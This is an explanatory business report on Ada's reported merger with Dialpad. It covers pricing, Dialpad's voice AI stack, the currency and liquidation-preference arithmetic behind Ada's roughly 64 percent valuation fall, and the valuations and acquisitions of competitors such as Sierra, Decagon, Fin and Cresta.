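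The list price also gives a rough check on the revenue estimate. At US$0.55 each, Ada would have to sell 256 million conversations a year to make US$141 million, and its total up to March 2026 was just under 1 billion. Platform and service fees would lower the number needed, and big customers' discounts would raise it. Revenue of US$141 million isn't impossible, but it would require a very high volume of conversations in one year.

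Murchison says Ada made the change because large companies want to know their costs in advance. "There were a lot of challenges with outcome-based pricing," he told Bessemer, adding that its popularity came from businesses that were still experimenting. Selling conversations in advance also benefits Ada because it makes income predictable, may bring in cash before Ada has to pay for running the models, and pays Ada for failed conversations, which also use computing power. These are considerable advantages for a company that has announced no funding round since 2021. However, customers who are disappointed with their agent can buy fewer conversations at renewal or leave.

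Other vendors have done the opposite. Zendesk, which sells customer service software, now charges for its AI agents only when they resolve a case, according to TechRadar's *Stop thinking of agents as software*. Most Ada customers choose to pay per conversation, but large companies with specific needs can still pay per resolution, according to Ada documentation cited in HappyRobot's *Ada Chatbot Pricing and Review [2026]*, a page by another AI vendor.

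## What is Dialpad, and what does it bring to the merger?

Dialpad's basic product, now called Dialpad Connect, replaces a business's desk phones with an app that works over the internet on a laptop or mobile phone. The company sells its contact-centre software as Dialpad Support and its sales tools as Dialpad Sell.

Most of Dialpad's AI so far has helped human staff do their jobs. If a caller says "refund", the software can show the employee a card with guidance while the caller is still talking. After the call, it writes a summary and estimates the customer's satisfaction without a survey. In *Dialpad*, another of Contrary's company profiles, Liu (2023) puts the accuracy of those estimates at 87 percent.

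### From Google Voice to contact centres

Craig Walker started his first internet phone company, also called Dialpad, in 2001, and Yahoo bought it four years later. Google bought his second, GrandCentral, for US$50 million in 2007 and turned it into Google Voice, which gave people a free phone number they could use from a web browser. Walker founded the present company in 2011 with Brian Peterson, an engineer who had worked on Google Voice. It first offered conference calls under the name UberConference, and Walker bought the Dialpad name back from Yahoo in 2013.

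Motorola signed up early, but other large companies were sceptical and slow to decide, so in 2016 Dialpad turned to mid-sized businesses. Walker later said he should have stayed with them longer, because "enterprise sales forces are expensive". Dialpad also came to rely on partners such as T-Mobile that sell its service to their own customers. According to Liu, partners brought in 60 percent of sales in the second quarter of 2021.

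Dialpad had made five acquisitions by October 2024. The most important was TalkIQ, a voice AI startup whose technology became the basis of Dialpad's speech recognition and call analysis. Liu dates the purchase to 2017, but *Dialpad Raises $170M for AI-Powered Cloud Communications* (2021) gives 2018. In 2020 Dialpad bought Highfive, which made video equipment for meeting rooms. In September and October 2021 it bought Kare Knowledgeware, which searches and organises a company's information, and Koopid, which handles chat and other digital channels. The fifth acquisition was Surfboard, a London company whose software schedules contact-centre staff.

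### Value, revenue and customers

In October 2020 Dialpad (2020) announced that it had raised US$100 million at a valuation of just over US$1.2 billion. It then raised more money and later put the round's total at US$126 million. In December 2021 the investment firm ICONIQ Capital led a US$170 million round that valued Dialpad at US$2.2 billion, according to Reuters' *Communications platform Dialpad valued at $2.2 bln after ICONIQ Capital-led funding* (2021). Liu listed no newer valuation in May 2023.

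If the merger used Dialpad's earlier valuation of US$2.2 billion (about C$3.1 billion), Ada's owners would get roughly 16 percent of the combined company. If Dialpad's value has since halved, they would get about 28 percent.

Revenue gives some idea of which is more likely. Dialpad's ARR passed US$100 million by October 2020, US$200 million by April 2023 and US$300 million by October 2024. It grew a little over 30 percent a year in both periods, which matches the revenue growth that Dialpad (2024) reported. The 2020 figure was "committed" ARR, which usually includes signed contracts that haven't started yet, so early growth may have been slightly faster than this. Dialpad gave no newer total when it appointed a finance chief in March 2026. Another two years at 30 percent would have brought ARR to about US$500 million, but nothing public confirms that growth continued at that rate.

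By Liu's figures, Dialpad's listed competitors were worth between 1 and 5.1 times their revenue in May 2023. Even at the top of that range, Dialpad would need about US$430 million of revenue to be worth US$2.2 billion, its 2021 valuation. This suggests that the valuation depends on Dialpad having kept growing quickly, though the check is rough because the multiples are over three years old.

Customer numbers are much less reliable. Dialpad claimed more than 70,000 customers in October 2020 and more than 7,000 in May 2021, so one figure probably has an extra or missing zero. Liu gives more than 30,000 in one place and "over 3K" in another. The most recent figure, from Walker's year-end letter for 2025, is "30,000+ customers and partners", which counts the two groups together. Dialpad names Netflix, Motorola Solutions and the recruitment company Randstad among its customers.

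### Canadian ties

OMERS, the pension fund for municipal employees in Ontario, led Dialpad's 2020 round through its growth-investing arm and took a seat on the board. It invested again in 2021, and Dialpad still listed it as a backer in March 2026, so the fund probably owns part of the company that is merging with Ada.

Dialpad also has engineers in Canada. In May 2021, five years before the merger, it reported more than 160 full-time employees there, over a fifth of its workforce (Dialpad, 2021). It had offices in Vancouver and in Kitchener-Waterloo, about 100 kilometres west of Toronto. Its teams in Ontario and British Columbia worked on speech recognition and language processing, and it planned to hire more people.

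### How an AI agent answers the phone

Suppose the customer with the broken lamp phones the shop instead of opening a chat. A typical AI agent handles her call in four steps:

1. The phone network passes the call to the vendor's servers, which receive her voice as a stream of short pieces of audio.
2. A speech recognition model turns the audio into text while she talks, and the software decides when she has finished.
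3. A language model reads the text, looks up her order in the shop's system and writes a reply.
4. A speech synthesis model turns the reply into audio, and the servers play it down the line.

Some newer models take in sound and produce sound directly, without text in between. Dialpad's descriptions of its own system fit the four-step design.

A software company can buy nearly all of this from suppliers. Unify's *Sub-processors we engage* lists the outside companies behind its AI assistants. Twilio carries the calls, LiveKit moves the audio, Deepgram transcribes it, and Cartesia and ElevenLabs produce the voices. CallRail, which sells phone software, also gets its agents' voices from ElevenLabs and uses another supplier, Bandwidth, to reach the phone network.

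### Where the delay comes from

In ordinary conversation, people usually leave only about a fifth of a second between speakers. An AI agent has to fit several tasks into that gap. Dialpad has promoted its agents' speed but gave no delay figure in its main announcements, so the numbers below are made up to show how the time adds up when the customer asks where her refund is.

| What happens after she stops talking | Seconds |
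|---|---|
| The software waits to be sure she has finished | 0.5 |
| The speech recognition model completes the transcript | 0.1 |
| The language model decides to look up the order | 0.5 |
| The shop's order system responds | 0.8 |
| The language model starts its answer | 0.5 |
| The synthesis model produces the first words | 0.2 |
| The audio travels in both directions | 0.2 |
| Total | 2.8 |

A 2.8-second wait that nobody would notice in a web chat may make a customer on the phone think the line has gone dead and say "hello?", which the agent then has to treat as a new message.

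Vendors can hide some of the delay by overlapping the steps. The agent can start speaking its first sentence before the model has written the second, or say "let me find your order" during the lookup. A smaller language model also helps, since the model runs twice in this example. A faster voice would save little time, because synthesis takes only 0.2 of the 2.8 seconds. The shop's order system takes four times as long as synthesis, and Dialpad may have no control over it.

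### Why calls are harder than chats

When Salesforce, which sells customer service software, agreed to buy the voice AI company Cresta, it described voice as "where service is hardest to get right", according to *Salesforce to buy voice AI start-up Cresta for a reported $2.7bn* (Dina, 2026). Salesforce had a purchase to justify, but Sierra's benchmark results support this claim, since models scored lower on spoken tasks than on written ones.

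Interruptions are one reason. A chat customer presses Enter when she has finished, but a caller reading out an order number may stop halfway to find the rest of it. The agent talks over her if it waits only briefly, but a longer wait slows every reply in the call. The agent also has to stop when she interrupts, but not when she murmurs "mm-hm" or when a speakerphone picks up the agent's own voice. If she cuts in halfway through a sentence about the return deadline, the software has to track which words she heard, or the model will respond as if she knows the deadline.

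Accents and bad lines cause errors that spread to later steps. In the four-step design, the language model receives only the transcript, so if the recogniser writes "fifty" when the customer said "fifteen", the model can't check the audio. Long codes are especially difficult. If the recogniser gets each character right 98 percent of the time, and errors are independent, it gets a whole ten-character order number right only about 82 percent of the time (0.98¹⁰). The agent can read the number back for the customer to confirm, but that makes the call longer.

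Identity checks are also harder by phone. Customers on a shop's website have often logged in, which identifies them. A fraudster can fake a caller's number, so the agent may have to ask for a date of birth or a postcode, and a transcription error can lock out the real customer. Recognising her voice is less secure than it used to be, because software can now imitate a voice from a short recording. Sending a code to the phone number on her account is safer, provided she still has that phone.

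### Dialpad's own AI agents

Dialpad opened its platform for AI agents to selected customers on 9 October 2025. The agents work by voice and text, and can book appointments or look up orders. One of their first skills was checking callers' identities. At launch they spoke only English, according to Randall's analyst note for Info-Tech Research Group, *Dialpad Expands Into Autonomous CX With Agentic AI Platform Launch*.

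Dialpad (2025) claimed that the platform resolves "up to 70% of customer requests on day one". Roche (2025), in *Dialpad Launches an Agentic AI Platform, Calling It a 'World First'*, reported the claim as 60 to 70 percent. Dialpad didn't specify in its release how many businesses it measured, over what period, or what it counted as resolved. Because the claim is "up to" 70 percent, it would still be true if one early customer reached 70 percent and nine others reached 30.

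A result of 70 percent is believable for a business whose callers mostly want to book or move an appointment. It is much harder to believe as a typical first-day result, because Ada specialises in this work and reports an average of about 52 percent across its deployments.

Randall wrote that the platform's credibility would depend on verified outcomes, and expected measurable results from large deployments by mid-2026. In its March 2026 release, Dialpad quoted a customer, the healthcare company HOPCo, as saying the agents had shortened resolution times and improved patient satisfaction, but gave no figures for either. It also announced that 97 percent of its contact-centre customers use AI, but that figure appears to include call summaries and live coaching for human staff, so it is weak evidence about the agents.

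The same release introduced four tools. Skill Mining searches a business's past conversations for requests that an AI agent could take over. Staff can then build the agent in Agent Studio by describing what they want instead of writing code, and test it in Proving Ground before any customer talks to it. Guardian monitors live conversations to reduce the risk that an agent exposes private data.

These tools address a real difficulty. Law (2026), in *What If You Could Prove AI ROI Before You Deploy?*, cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that companies will cancel more than 40 percent of their AI agent projects by 2027. Skill Mining also benefits from Dialpad's existing phone business, because a company that already handles a business's calls can have years of transcripts to search, which a vendor that sells only the agent would have to request.

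Walker wants agents to answer every business call, including those from job applicants and suppliers. In his year-end letter for Dialpad, *2025 innovating at warp speed*, he predicted that in 2026 "you'll never press a button on a business call again". The date was far too optimistic, but the prediction explains why a phone company would want AI agents that do more than customer service.

### What Dialpad owns and what it buys

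Dialpad makes the software at the start of the chain and buys the voice at the end.

| Step | Dialpad's own | From others |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying the call | Phone and contact-centre software | Computing infrastructure, including Google Cloud as of 2021 |
| Speech to text | Speech recognition | None named |
| Reasoning | DialpadGPT, a small language model, and models for recognising intent and doing specific tasks | Large language models |
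| Acting in other systems | Connectors to those systems | The customer's own order, payment and booking software |
| Text to speech | None named | Rime |

Speech recognition is probably the most valuable AI component Dialpad owns, because every later step depends on the transcript. In 2024 Dialpad said its recogniser was the most accurate in tests against leading public models, but its announcement included no scores.

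Dialpad hasn't disclosed how it divides the reasoning between its own models and other companies'. Its help page *Data Security & AI Language Models* names Google's Vertex and OpenAI as examples of outside suppliers. Walker stresses in the letter that DialpadGPT is small, so the harder decisions, such as whether a refund rule covers a lamp that arrived broken, probably go to the outside models.

The voices come from Rime, a speech company founded in 2022. Under an agreement announced on 10 September 2026, less than two months before news of the merger, Rime became the "premier" supplier of synthetic speech for all of Dialpad's voice agents. Walker said Rime's voices felt the most natural of those Dialpad tested and captured emotion best. Neither company published the test results, the price or any measurement of delay, although Rime describes its speech as "low-latency". Rime also advertises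 that its voices read phone numbers back smoothly, which matters when an agent has to confirm what it heard. "Premier" doesn't necessarily mean exclusive. Dialpad could also replace Rime fairly easily, since any speech synthesis model turns text into audio.

Competitors can buy similar language models and voices, but they would find it much harder to acquire Dialpad's phone customers or the more than 12 billion minutes of conversation its AI has processed. Walker's letter calls Dialpad's "proprietary training data" a moat, or lasting advantage over competitors. But the help page tells customers, "Your data is always your property", so how the combined company can use those conversations will depend on its contracts with customers.

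## How far did Ada's value fall, and did others funded in 2021 fall as far?

Ada's value fell by about 64 percent in US dollars between May 2021 and November 2026, and by about 59 percent in Canadian dollars. Some Canadian technology companies that raised money in the same period did much worse, while others have at least doubled in value.

### The currency arithmetic

Ada's value fell by more than half from 2021, though readers could easily miss this in BetaKit's report on the merger. The headline put the value at "$600 million", directly above a line that gave the 2021 value as "$1.2 billion USD", but the $600 million is in Canadian dollars, which are worth less than US dollars.

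On 4 November 2026, the day Ada confirmed the merger, a US dollar bought C$1.3979, according to Morningstar's *Dollar Loses 0.22% to 1.3979 Canadian Dollars* (2026), so C$600 million was worth about US$429 million. At the 27 November rate of C$1.4247, from the Bank of Canada's *daily exchange rates* (2026), the same sum was worth US$421 million, and the fall in Ada's value was 65 percent.

Measuring the fall in Canadian dollars requires converting Ada's 2021 value at the 2021 exchange rate. The Federal Reserve's *Foreign Exchange Rates* (2021) gives an average of C$1.2125 to the US dollar for May 2021, so Ada was then worth about C$1.46 billion.

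| Currency | May 2021 | November 2026 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| US dollars | US$1,200 million | US$429 million | 64% |
| Canadian dollars | C$1,455 million | C$600 million | 59% |
| Mixed up | US$1,200 million | C$600 million | 50% (wrong) |

The first two rows are both correct, but they differ because the US dollar gained about 15 percent against the Canadian dollar over the period. Canadians holding US-dollar assets therefore made a currency gain that offset part of the loss. The starting month also matters because the Canadian dollar peaked that May (Statistics Canada, 2021). At April's average exchange rate, the fall in Canadian dollars is 60 percent.

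BetaKit converts the 2021 valuation to about C$1.7 billion using the 2026 exchange rate. Ada's value in Canadian dollars was lower than that in 2021, but the conversion still gives the right percentage fall for a US investor because it applies one rate to both values.

The US dollar figure is more relevant to most investors in the 2021 round, which was raised in US dollars, largely from American funds. The Canadian dollar figure, 59 percent, would matter more to employees in Toronto, who spend Canadian dollars.

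The price of one share may have fallen by a different percentage than either figure, because companies like Ada keep issuing shares to employees, which divides the same value among more shares. If Ada has 10 percent more shares than in 2021, each has lost about 67 percent of its value in US dollars.

### Why the C$600 million is softer than cash

The deal reportedly pays Ada's owners in unlisted shares, so the value of their stake depends on what Dialpad is worth. The table assumes that Ada's own business is worth US$429 million and uses two values for Dialpad, its December 2021 valuation of US$2.2 billion and half of that. It compares the value the negotiators might have agreed on with the true value that a later sale might reveal.

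| Dialpad's value in the agreement | Share for Ada's owners | Worth if Dialpad's true value is US$2.2 billion | Worth if it is US$1.1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| US$2.2 billion | 16.3% | US$429 million | US$250 million |
| US$1.1 billion | 28.1% | US$738 million | US$429 million |

If the negotiators used Dialpad's old valuation and the company is really worth half as much, Ada's owners have lost 79 percent since 2021 rather than 64 percent. If the negotiators assumed half the old valuation and Dialpad is really worth all of it, the loss is 39 percent. The value of a US$429 million cash payment would not depend on what Dialpad is worth.

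The table also shows that if Dialpad is worth US$2.2 billion, about 84 percent of the value of the new shares held by Ada's owners comes from Dialpad's business and 16 percent from Ada's.

The 2021 valuation is also uncertain, because it treated every share in Ada as worth what the new investors paid for theirs. Venture capital investors usually buy preferred shares, which carry rights that employees' ordinary shares lack. If Ada's investors did, the ordinary shares were worth less than that price, and Ada was worth less than US$1.2 billion in 2021.

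### Who would bear the loss

The most important of those rights here is the liquidation preference, an investor's right to be paid a set sum before ordinary shareholders when a company is sold. In its standard form, the investor can either take back the money it invested or take its proportional share of the sale price.

Pine's *we've joined the unicorn club*, Ada's announcement of the 2021 round, gives the figures for an example. The investors' US$130 million probably bought a 10.8 percent stake, which is worth about US$46 million at the merger's value. With a standard liquidation preference, they would take their US$130 million back instead. They would choose the proportional share only if the company sold for more than US$1.2 billion.

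The extra US$84 million has to come from the other owners, who would get US$299 million instead of US$383 million. An employee who owned 0.1 percent of Ada had shares worth US$1.2 million on paper in 2021. Those shares would now be worth US$429,000 without the preference and about US$336,000 with it. In that second case, the employee would have lost 72 percent and the 2021 investors nothing, while the company's value fell by 64 percent.

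Some preferences leave less for other shareholders. An investor with a double preference would take US$260 million. An investor with a "participating" preference would get its US$130 million back plus 10.8 percent of what was left, for a total of about US$162 million.

This example leaves out the earlier investors, who may also have preferences. They probably paid much less for their shares, so many of them would do better with a proportional share. Pine puts Ada's total funding at US$200 million. Even if every investor took back its money, more than half of the US$429 million would remain, so standard preferences alone wouldn't leave employees with nothing.

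Ada's actual terms are not public, and neither is whether this merger triggers them. Preferences often apply when a company's owners end up with a minority of the merged business, as Ada's probably will. But investors can waive them, or exchange their preferred shares for new ones in the combined company that keep a preference for a later sale. The reported deal is all in shares, so any preference it triggered would presumably be paid in shares. Those shares would be worth US$130 million only if the negotiators had valued them correctly.

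### How value can fall while revenue doubles

Ada reported in March 2026 that its revenue had more than doubled in a year. That is compatible with a large fall in value, because investors often value software companies as a multiple of their revenue:

value = revenue × multiple

If revenue doubles and the multiple falls by three quarters, the value halves.

Ada's own multiple seems to have fallen much further than that. Pine wrote in 2021 that revenue had grown almost sixfold in less than three years. If it started from the US$4 million that Ada reportedly made in a fiscal year around 2018, it had reached about US$24 million, and the valuation was 50 times revenue. The valuation was 67 times GetLatka's estimate of revenue for March 2020, and still 26 times its estimate for late 2022, a year and a half after the round.

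The best available guess at Ada's 2026 revenue is US$141 million, so US$429 million is about three times revenue. On these figures, Ada's revenue grew almost sixfold after the 2021 round while its multiple fell by 94 percent. The revenue figures are unreliable, but even if revenue were only US$70 million, the multiple would be about six, still far below any of the estimates for 2021.

Ada's 2021 multiple was high even for that year, when investors often paid well over ten times yearly revenue for listed subscription software companies. By May 2023, Dialpad's listed competitors traded at 1 to 5.1 times revenue. In July 2026, TouchBistro, a Toronto company that sells payment and ordering software to restaurants, reportedly sold for C$100 million, or 1.4 times its annual revenue of about C$70 million (Scott, 2026, *TouchBistro acquired by subsidiary of Constellation Software*). TouchBistro had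 been losing customers, so its multiple is probably near the bottom of the range for 2026.

A simple formula shows why multiples can move this far. For a company that grows at a steady rate forever,

multiple = *p* / (*r* − *g*)

where *p* is the share of revenue that ends up as profit for the owners, *r* is the yearly return that investors demand, and *g* is the yearly growth rate. The numbers below are made up, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above.

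| What changes | *p* | *r* | *g* | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30% | 8% | 5% | 10 |
| Investors demand a higher return | 30% | 10% | 5% | 6 |
| Profit margins shrink | 20% | 10% | 5% | 4 |
| Growth slows | 20% | 10% | 3% | 2.9 |

None of these changes is dramatic, but together they remove 71 percent of the company's value before it has lost a single customer.

Rising interest rates after 2021 caused the first kind of change, because investors who can earn more on safe bonds demand higher returns from risky startups. In 2026, investors feared that AI would cause the other two. Scott mentions the Canadian version of this worry, "an AI-driven SaaSpocalypse". SaaS, or software as a service, is software sold by subscription. The fear is that AI makes software so cheap to write that customers build their own, or that new competitors copy existing products and push prices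 down. Many vendors also charge for each employee who uses their product, so they would lose revenue if AI let their customers manage with fewer staff.

Ada sells AI agents and mostly charges by the conversation, so it should be less exposed than most software companies when its customers employ fewer staff, and may even gain. But cheap software also helps Ada's competitors, and AI agents cost more to run than ordinary software because the vendor pays for a language model in every conversation.

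Sacra estimates Ada's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of running the service, at 60 to 70 percent. Suppose an ordinary software company has a gross margin of 80 percent and spends 50 percent of its revenue on staff, sales and everything else, leaving 30 percent as profit. With a gross margin of 65 percent and the same other costs, it would keep 15 percent, and the formula would halve its multiple. Sacra is a weak source on Ada, so this is only a rough estimate of the effect. Ada's move towards smaller models should lower its costs.

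Even so, a multiple of three is surprisingly low for a company that has just doubled its revenue. Suppose investors expected Ada's revenue to double in each of the next two years, and expected the company to be valued at 2.9 times revenue after that, as in the table's last row. In two years it would be worth 11.6 times its present revenue. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, its value today would be more than nine times its present revenue, ignoring any profits or losses in the meantime.

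Several explanations are possible. Ada's revenue could be well below US$141 million, or the two sides may not have expected its growth to last. Ada may also have had a weak bargaining position, since it had announced no funding round in more than five years. The public figures don't show which of these explanations are right, but the first seems likely to be at least part of the answer because the revenue estimate is so unreliable.

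### What happened to other Canadian companies

BetaKit wrote in its article on the merger that many other Canadian technology firms are struggling to grow into the valuations at which they raised money, and linked to TouchBistro as an example.

TouchBistro's investors did far worse than Ada's. Harris Computer, a subsidiary of the Canadian software group Constellation Software, announced the purchase on 7 July 2026. *The Globe and Mail* reported the price of C$100 million, against C$270 million that TouchBistro had raised in venture capital. OMERS, the Ontario pension fund that has also backed Dialpad, invested about C$140 million and will get about C$2 million back, according to Stockwatch's *Globe says Constellation unit scores TouchBistro* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's report. Employees got nothing for their ordinary shares. (The reports don't mark the currency, but their figure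 for a 2019 funding round matches one that the law firm Torys gives in Canadian dollars.)

The sale also shows how unevenly owners can share a price. If investors had split the C$100 million in proportion to the venture capital they put in, OMERS would have received about C$52 million. Most of the money probably went to lenders or investors who were entitled to be paid first. TouchBistro had taken loans as well as selling shares, and one of its lenders, Francisco Partners, had restructured the company's finances the year before.

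But TouchBistro isn't a very good match for Ada. Torys' *OMERS Growth Equity leads C$158 million funding for TouchBistro* (2019) dates its big round to September 2019, so its investors weren't paying 2021 prices. AI can also explain only part of TouchBistro's decline. The pandemic hurt its restaurant customers, while it sent more questions to Ada's chatbots, and TouchBistro faced a strong American competitor, Toast. It shrank from 23,000 restaurants to 16,000 under its second chief executive, and it turned down takeover enquiries that valued it at hundreds of millions of dollars.

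Convictional, a company from Kitchener-Waterloo, closed on 27 August 2026. It had raised nearly US$49 million and planned to return just under half to investors, according to *Convictional to shut down, return investor money, after AI-era pivot falls short* (Scott, 2026). Its first product connected retailers with suppliers and reached about US$2 million in yearly revenue. Convictional sold that business in early 2025 and tried to build an alternative to the workplace chat app Slack.

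AI seems to have played a more direct part at Convictional. Its chief executive, Roger Kirkness, told BetaKit that "what people want in this area, they are building themselves". This fits one version of the fear about software, that customers will build their own, but Kirkness was explaining why his own product didn't sell. He chose to stop while Convictional still had enough cash for several years, and its investors got back more per dollar than OMERS did from TouchBistro, which kept going.

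A fairer comparison uses a list made before the outcomes were known. When Ada raised money in 2021, Goodmans named two other Canadian companies that had become unicorns (startups worth more than US$1 billion) during the pandemic. They were Wealthsimple, which offers investing and banking services, and Clio, which makes software for law firms.

Wealthsimple and Clio have both gained value since 2021. Wealthsimple raised money at a valuation of C$5 billion in May 2021 and C$10 billion in October 2025. Clio's valuation rose from US$1.6 billion in April 2021 to US$5 billion in November 2025. Clio is the closer match for Ada because it also sells subscription software to businesses. It was still expanding in October 2026, when it bought Page, whose AI software tracks new legislation (Scott, 2026, *Clio acquires Page to support push into proactive legal intelligence*). But the later valuations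 are both about a year old, so they may not reflect the worries about software in 2026.

Cohere, a Toronto company that develops its own language models, has risen the most in value. In April 2026 it announced a plan to combine with Aleph Alpha, a German competitor, and the *Financial Times* reported that the combined company would be worth around US$20 billion. *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Riehl, 2026) reports that the two agreed terms in September. In 2021 Cohere was a two-year-old startup worth a tiny fraction of US$20 billion.

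Like Ada's C$600 million, the US$20 billion is a weak measure because it is a reported value for a combination of two private companies. Cohere was reportedly close to raising US$2 billion to US$3 billion, which may soon provide a better test, since new investors paying cash have a reason to check the price.

| Company | Starting point | Latest price or outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | Two-year-old startup in 2021 | About US$20 billion with Aleph Alpha, reported April 2026 | Up many times over |
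| Clio | US$1.6 billion, April 2021 | US$5 billion, November 2025 | Roughly tripled |
| Wealthsimple | C$5 billion, May 2021 | C$10 billion, October 2025 | Doubled |
| Ada | US$1.2 billion, May 2021 | US$429 million, November 2026 | Down 64% |
| Convictional | Nearly US$49 million raised | Closed August 2026 | Just under half of the money returned |
| TouchBistro | C$270 million raised | Sold for C$100 million, July 2026 | Price 63% below the money raised |

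The last two rows compare the outcome with the money raised rather than with an earlier valuation. Ada looks much better by that measure, because US$429 million is more than twice the US$200 million it had raised by 2021.

### Is Ada typical?

Six companies are too few to give a reliable average, and they are not a random sample. Closures and cheap sales make the news, so a list of them makes failure look more common than it is. New funding rounds have the opposite bias, because companies like to announce a higher valuation and can avoid a lower one by not raising money.

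Suppose investors valued 20 companies at US$1 billion each in 2021. Five years later, four have doubled in value and announced new rounds, and four have sold for US$200 million each. The other 12 have announced nothing and are worth US$500 million each. The sales alone show a fall of 80 percent, and the funding rounds alone show a rise of 100 percent. Together, those eight companies show an average rise of 10 percent. But the average across all 20 companies is a fall of 26 percent, and the typical company has lost half its value.

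Until the merger in November 2026, Ada was among the companies that had shown no public fall in value. Sacra still listed it at US$1.2 billion that year. Most of the fall had probably happened long before the merger, as valuation multiples came down after 2021.

Ada is therefore probably typical of subscription software companies that raised money at 2021 prices in that its revenue grew but its value still fell. It is much less certain whether 64 percent is a large or small fall for that group. The market as a whole doesn't fully explain Ada's fall, because Clio, which also sells software to businesses and raised money in the same country within weeks of Ada, roughly tripled in value over the next four and a half years.

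## What were Ada's competitors worth, and who was buying them?

In late November 2026, investors valued Sierra, the AI agent company behind tau-bench, at US$30 billion, about 70 times the value reported for Ada. The busiest buyer was Salesforce, whose software stores businesses' customer records. Between June and November, it agreed to buy two of Ada's other competitors, Fin and Cresta, for a total of about US$6.3 billion.

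| Company | Event | Date (2026) | Value | Basis | Yearly revenue or ARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra | Raising US$1.75 billion | 23 November | US$30 billion | Official | Over US$400 million (official) |
| Sierra | Raised US$950 million | May | US$15.8 billion | Reported | US$200 million (estimate) |
| Decagon | Raised US$250 million | January | US$4.5 billion | Official | US$100 million in July (estimate) |
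| Fin | Salesforce agreed to buy it | 15 June | About US$3.6 billion | Official | – |
| Cresta | Salesforce agreed to buy it | 2 November | US$2.7 billion | Reported, one source | – |
| Yellow.ai | Plans to list on Nasdaq | August | About US$550 million | Official | Over US$34 million in 2025 (unaudited) |
| Ada | Agreed to merge with Dialpad | November | US$429 million (C$600 million) | Reported, one source | US$141 million (unreliable estimate) |
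| Level AI | Five9 agreed to buy it | November | – | – | – |
| Boost.ai | Automation Anywhere bought it | 24 November | Undisclosed | – | – |

Dashes mark missing figures. "Official" means that a company involved has published the value, not that anyone outside has checked it.

### Sierra and Decagon

Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Clay Bavor, who came from Google, founded Sierra in 2023. Sierra raised US$950 million in May 2026, according to Clauday's *Sierra Just Raised $950M. The Customer Service Bet Is Now a War*, which counted two other rounds of more than US$100 million for customer service AI companies in the same nine days. Sierra's latest round came 19 days after Ada confirmed its merger, but it may not have closed, because Sierra's *Series F (Building the digital front door)* (2026) describes the company as still "raising" the money.

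Sierra's value nearly doubled between the two rounds, but its revenue grew just as fast. Sacra estimates that Sierra's ARR was US$26 million at the end of 2024, US$130 million a year later, US$200 million in May 2026 and US$400 million in October. Sierra was therefore valued at about 79 times ARR in May and 75 times in November. Sacra has made mistakes about Ada, but its latest figure for Sierra matches the company's own.

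Sierra reports that half of its customers have yearly revenue above US$1 billion, and a quarter are above US$10 billion. Its customers include the banks JPMorganChase, Wells Fargo and HSBC. Sierra charges them for outcomes, such as a resolved problem or a completed loan application. Old, heavily regulated banks are therefore buying from a vendor that charges this way, which is some evidence against Murchison's argument that outcome-based pricing mostly appealed to businesses that were still experimenting.

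Decagon, also founded in 2023, is much smaller. Decagon (2026) announced in January that its new funding round had tripled its valuation to US$4.5 billion in under six months. That figure includes the US$250 million raised, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Customer Support Startup Decagon Valued at $4.5 Billion* (2026). Decagon also said it had signed more than 100 large new customers in a year, including Deutsche Telekom and the car rental company Avis Budget Group.

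Sacra's *Decagon* puts the company's revenue at US$35 million a year in October 2025. Three months later, investors valued it at US$4.5 billion, nearly 130 times that revenue. A later Sacra estimate, relayed by AI Engineer, has revenue reaching US$100 million a year in July 2026, which would make the same valuation 45 times revenue.

In October, *Business Insider* reported that Decagon had hired an investment bank to weigh takeover interest and had held early talks with ServiceNow, which sells software for handling companies' internal requests, such as laptop repairs. Decagon might raise money instead if no deal followed, according to *AI Agent 新創 Decagon 傳洽談出售，ServiceNow 考慮出手* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the report. ServiceNow denied having shown any interest (PYMNTS, *ServiceNow Denies Reports of Takeover Interest in AI Agent Startup Decagon*, 2026). The denial leaves open whether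 Decagon was looking for other buyers.

A company can hire a bank to explore a sale just to find out what it is worth, so doing so isn't necessarily a sign of trouble. The one hint that Decagon's value had slipped is TrueUp's estimate of US$3.0 billion in July 2026, based on the secondary market, where employees and early investors sell shares they already own. But those shares often lack the liquidation preferences that new investors get, so they tend to sell at a discount even when the company is doing well.

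### What the buyers lacked

Salesforce already sold Agentforce, its software for building AI agents, and reported that the product had reached US$1.2 billion of ARR, three times as much as a year earlier (Salesforce, 2026). But Agentforce suits companies that want to design an agent in detail, and many smaller businesses want one that works soon after they switch it on.

Fin sells that kind of agent. The company started in 2011 as Intercom and took the name of its AI agent in March 2026. *Salesforce to acquire customer service automation startup Fin for $3.6B* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Salesforce will use Fin's technology to offer ready-made workflows. Salesforce also gained Fin's AI team, its more than 30,000 customers, and Apex, a language model that Fin developed for customer support. Fin reported in February that Apex resolved 2.8 percent more requests than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet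 4.6 and started replying sooner.

The main gain for Fin was access to Salesforce's customers. Fin's chief executive, Eoghan McCabe, said the company could now spread its technology much faster than it could have alone. Salesforce had expected to complete the purchase between November 2026 and January 2027, but completed it by 10 September, according to *Salesforce closes Fin and weighs a $2bn Listen Labs deal* (Dina, 2026).

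Only part of Fin's revenue can be estimated, so it is hard to judge how generous the US$3.6 billion price was. Deutscher says Fin resolves more than 2 million requests a week, which would bring in about US$103 million a year at the list price of US$0.99 each. The purchase price is about 35 times that. Large customers probably pay less than the list price, but Fin also earns money from its older software for human support staff, so the purchase price may be far less than 35 times its total revenue.

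Salesforce was buying Cresta for its voice agents, which handle phone calls for Marriott, Comcast and Alaska Airlines. Cresta's software also coaches human staff during calls. Salesforce plans to connect it to Service Cloud, its customer service software, so that a business can see each call alongside the customer's history and what happened afterwards. Salesforce did not disclose a price. The US$2.7 billion figure comes from one person familiar with the deal, quoted in The Information's *Salesforce Acquires Startup Cresta for $2.7 Billion*.

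Dina reports that Cresta will continue to work with the phone systems its customers already use. Without that promise, an airline that had just installed another company's phone system might have had to choose between that system and Cresta's agents.

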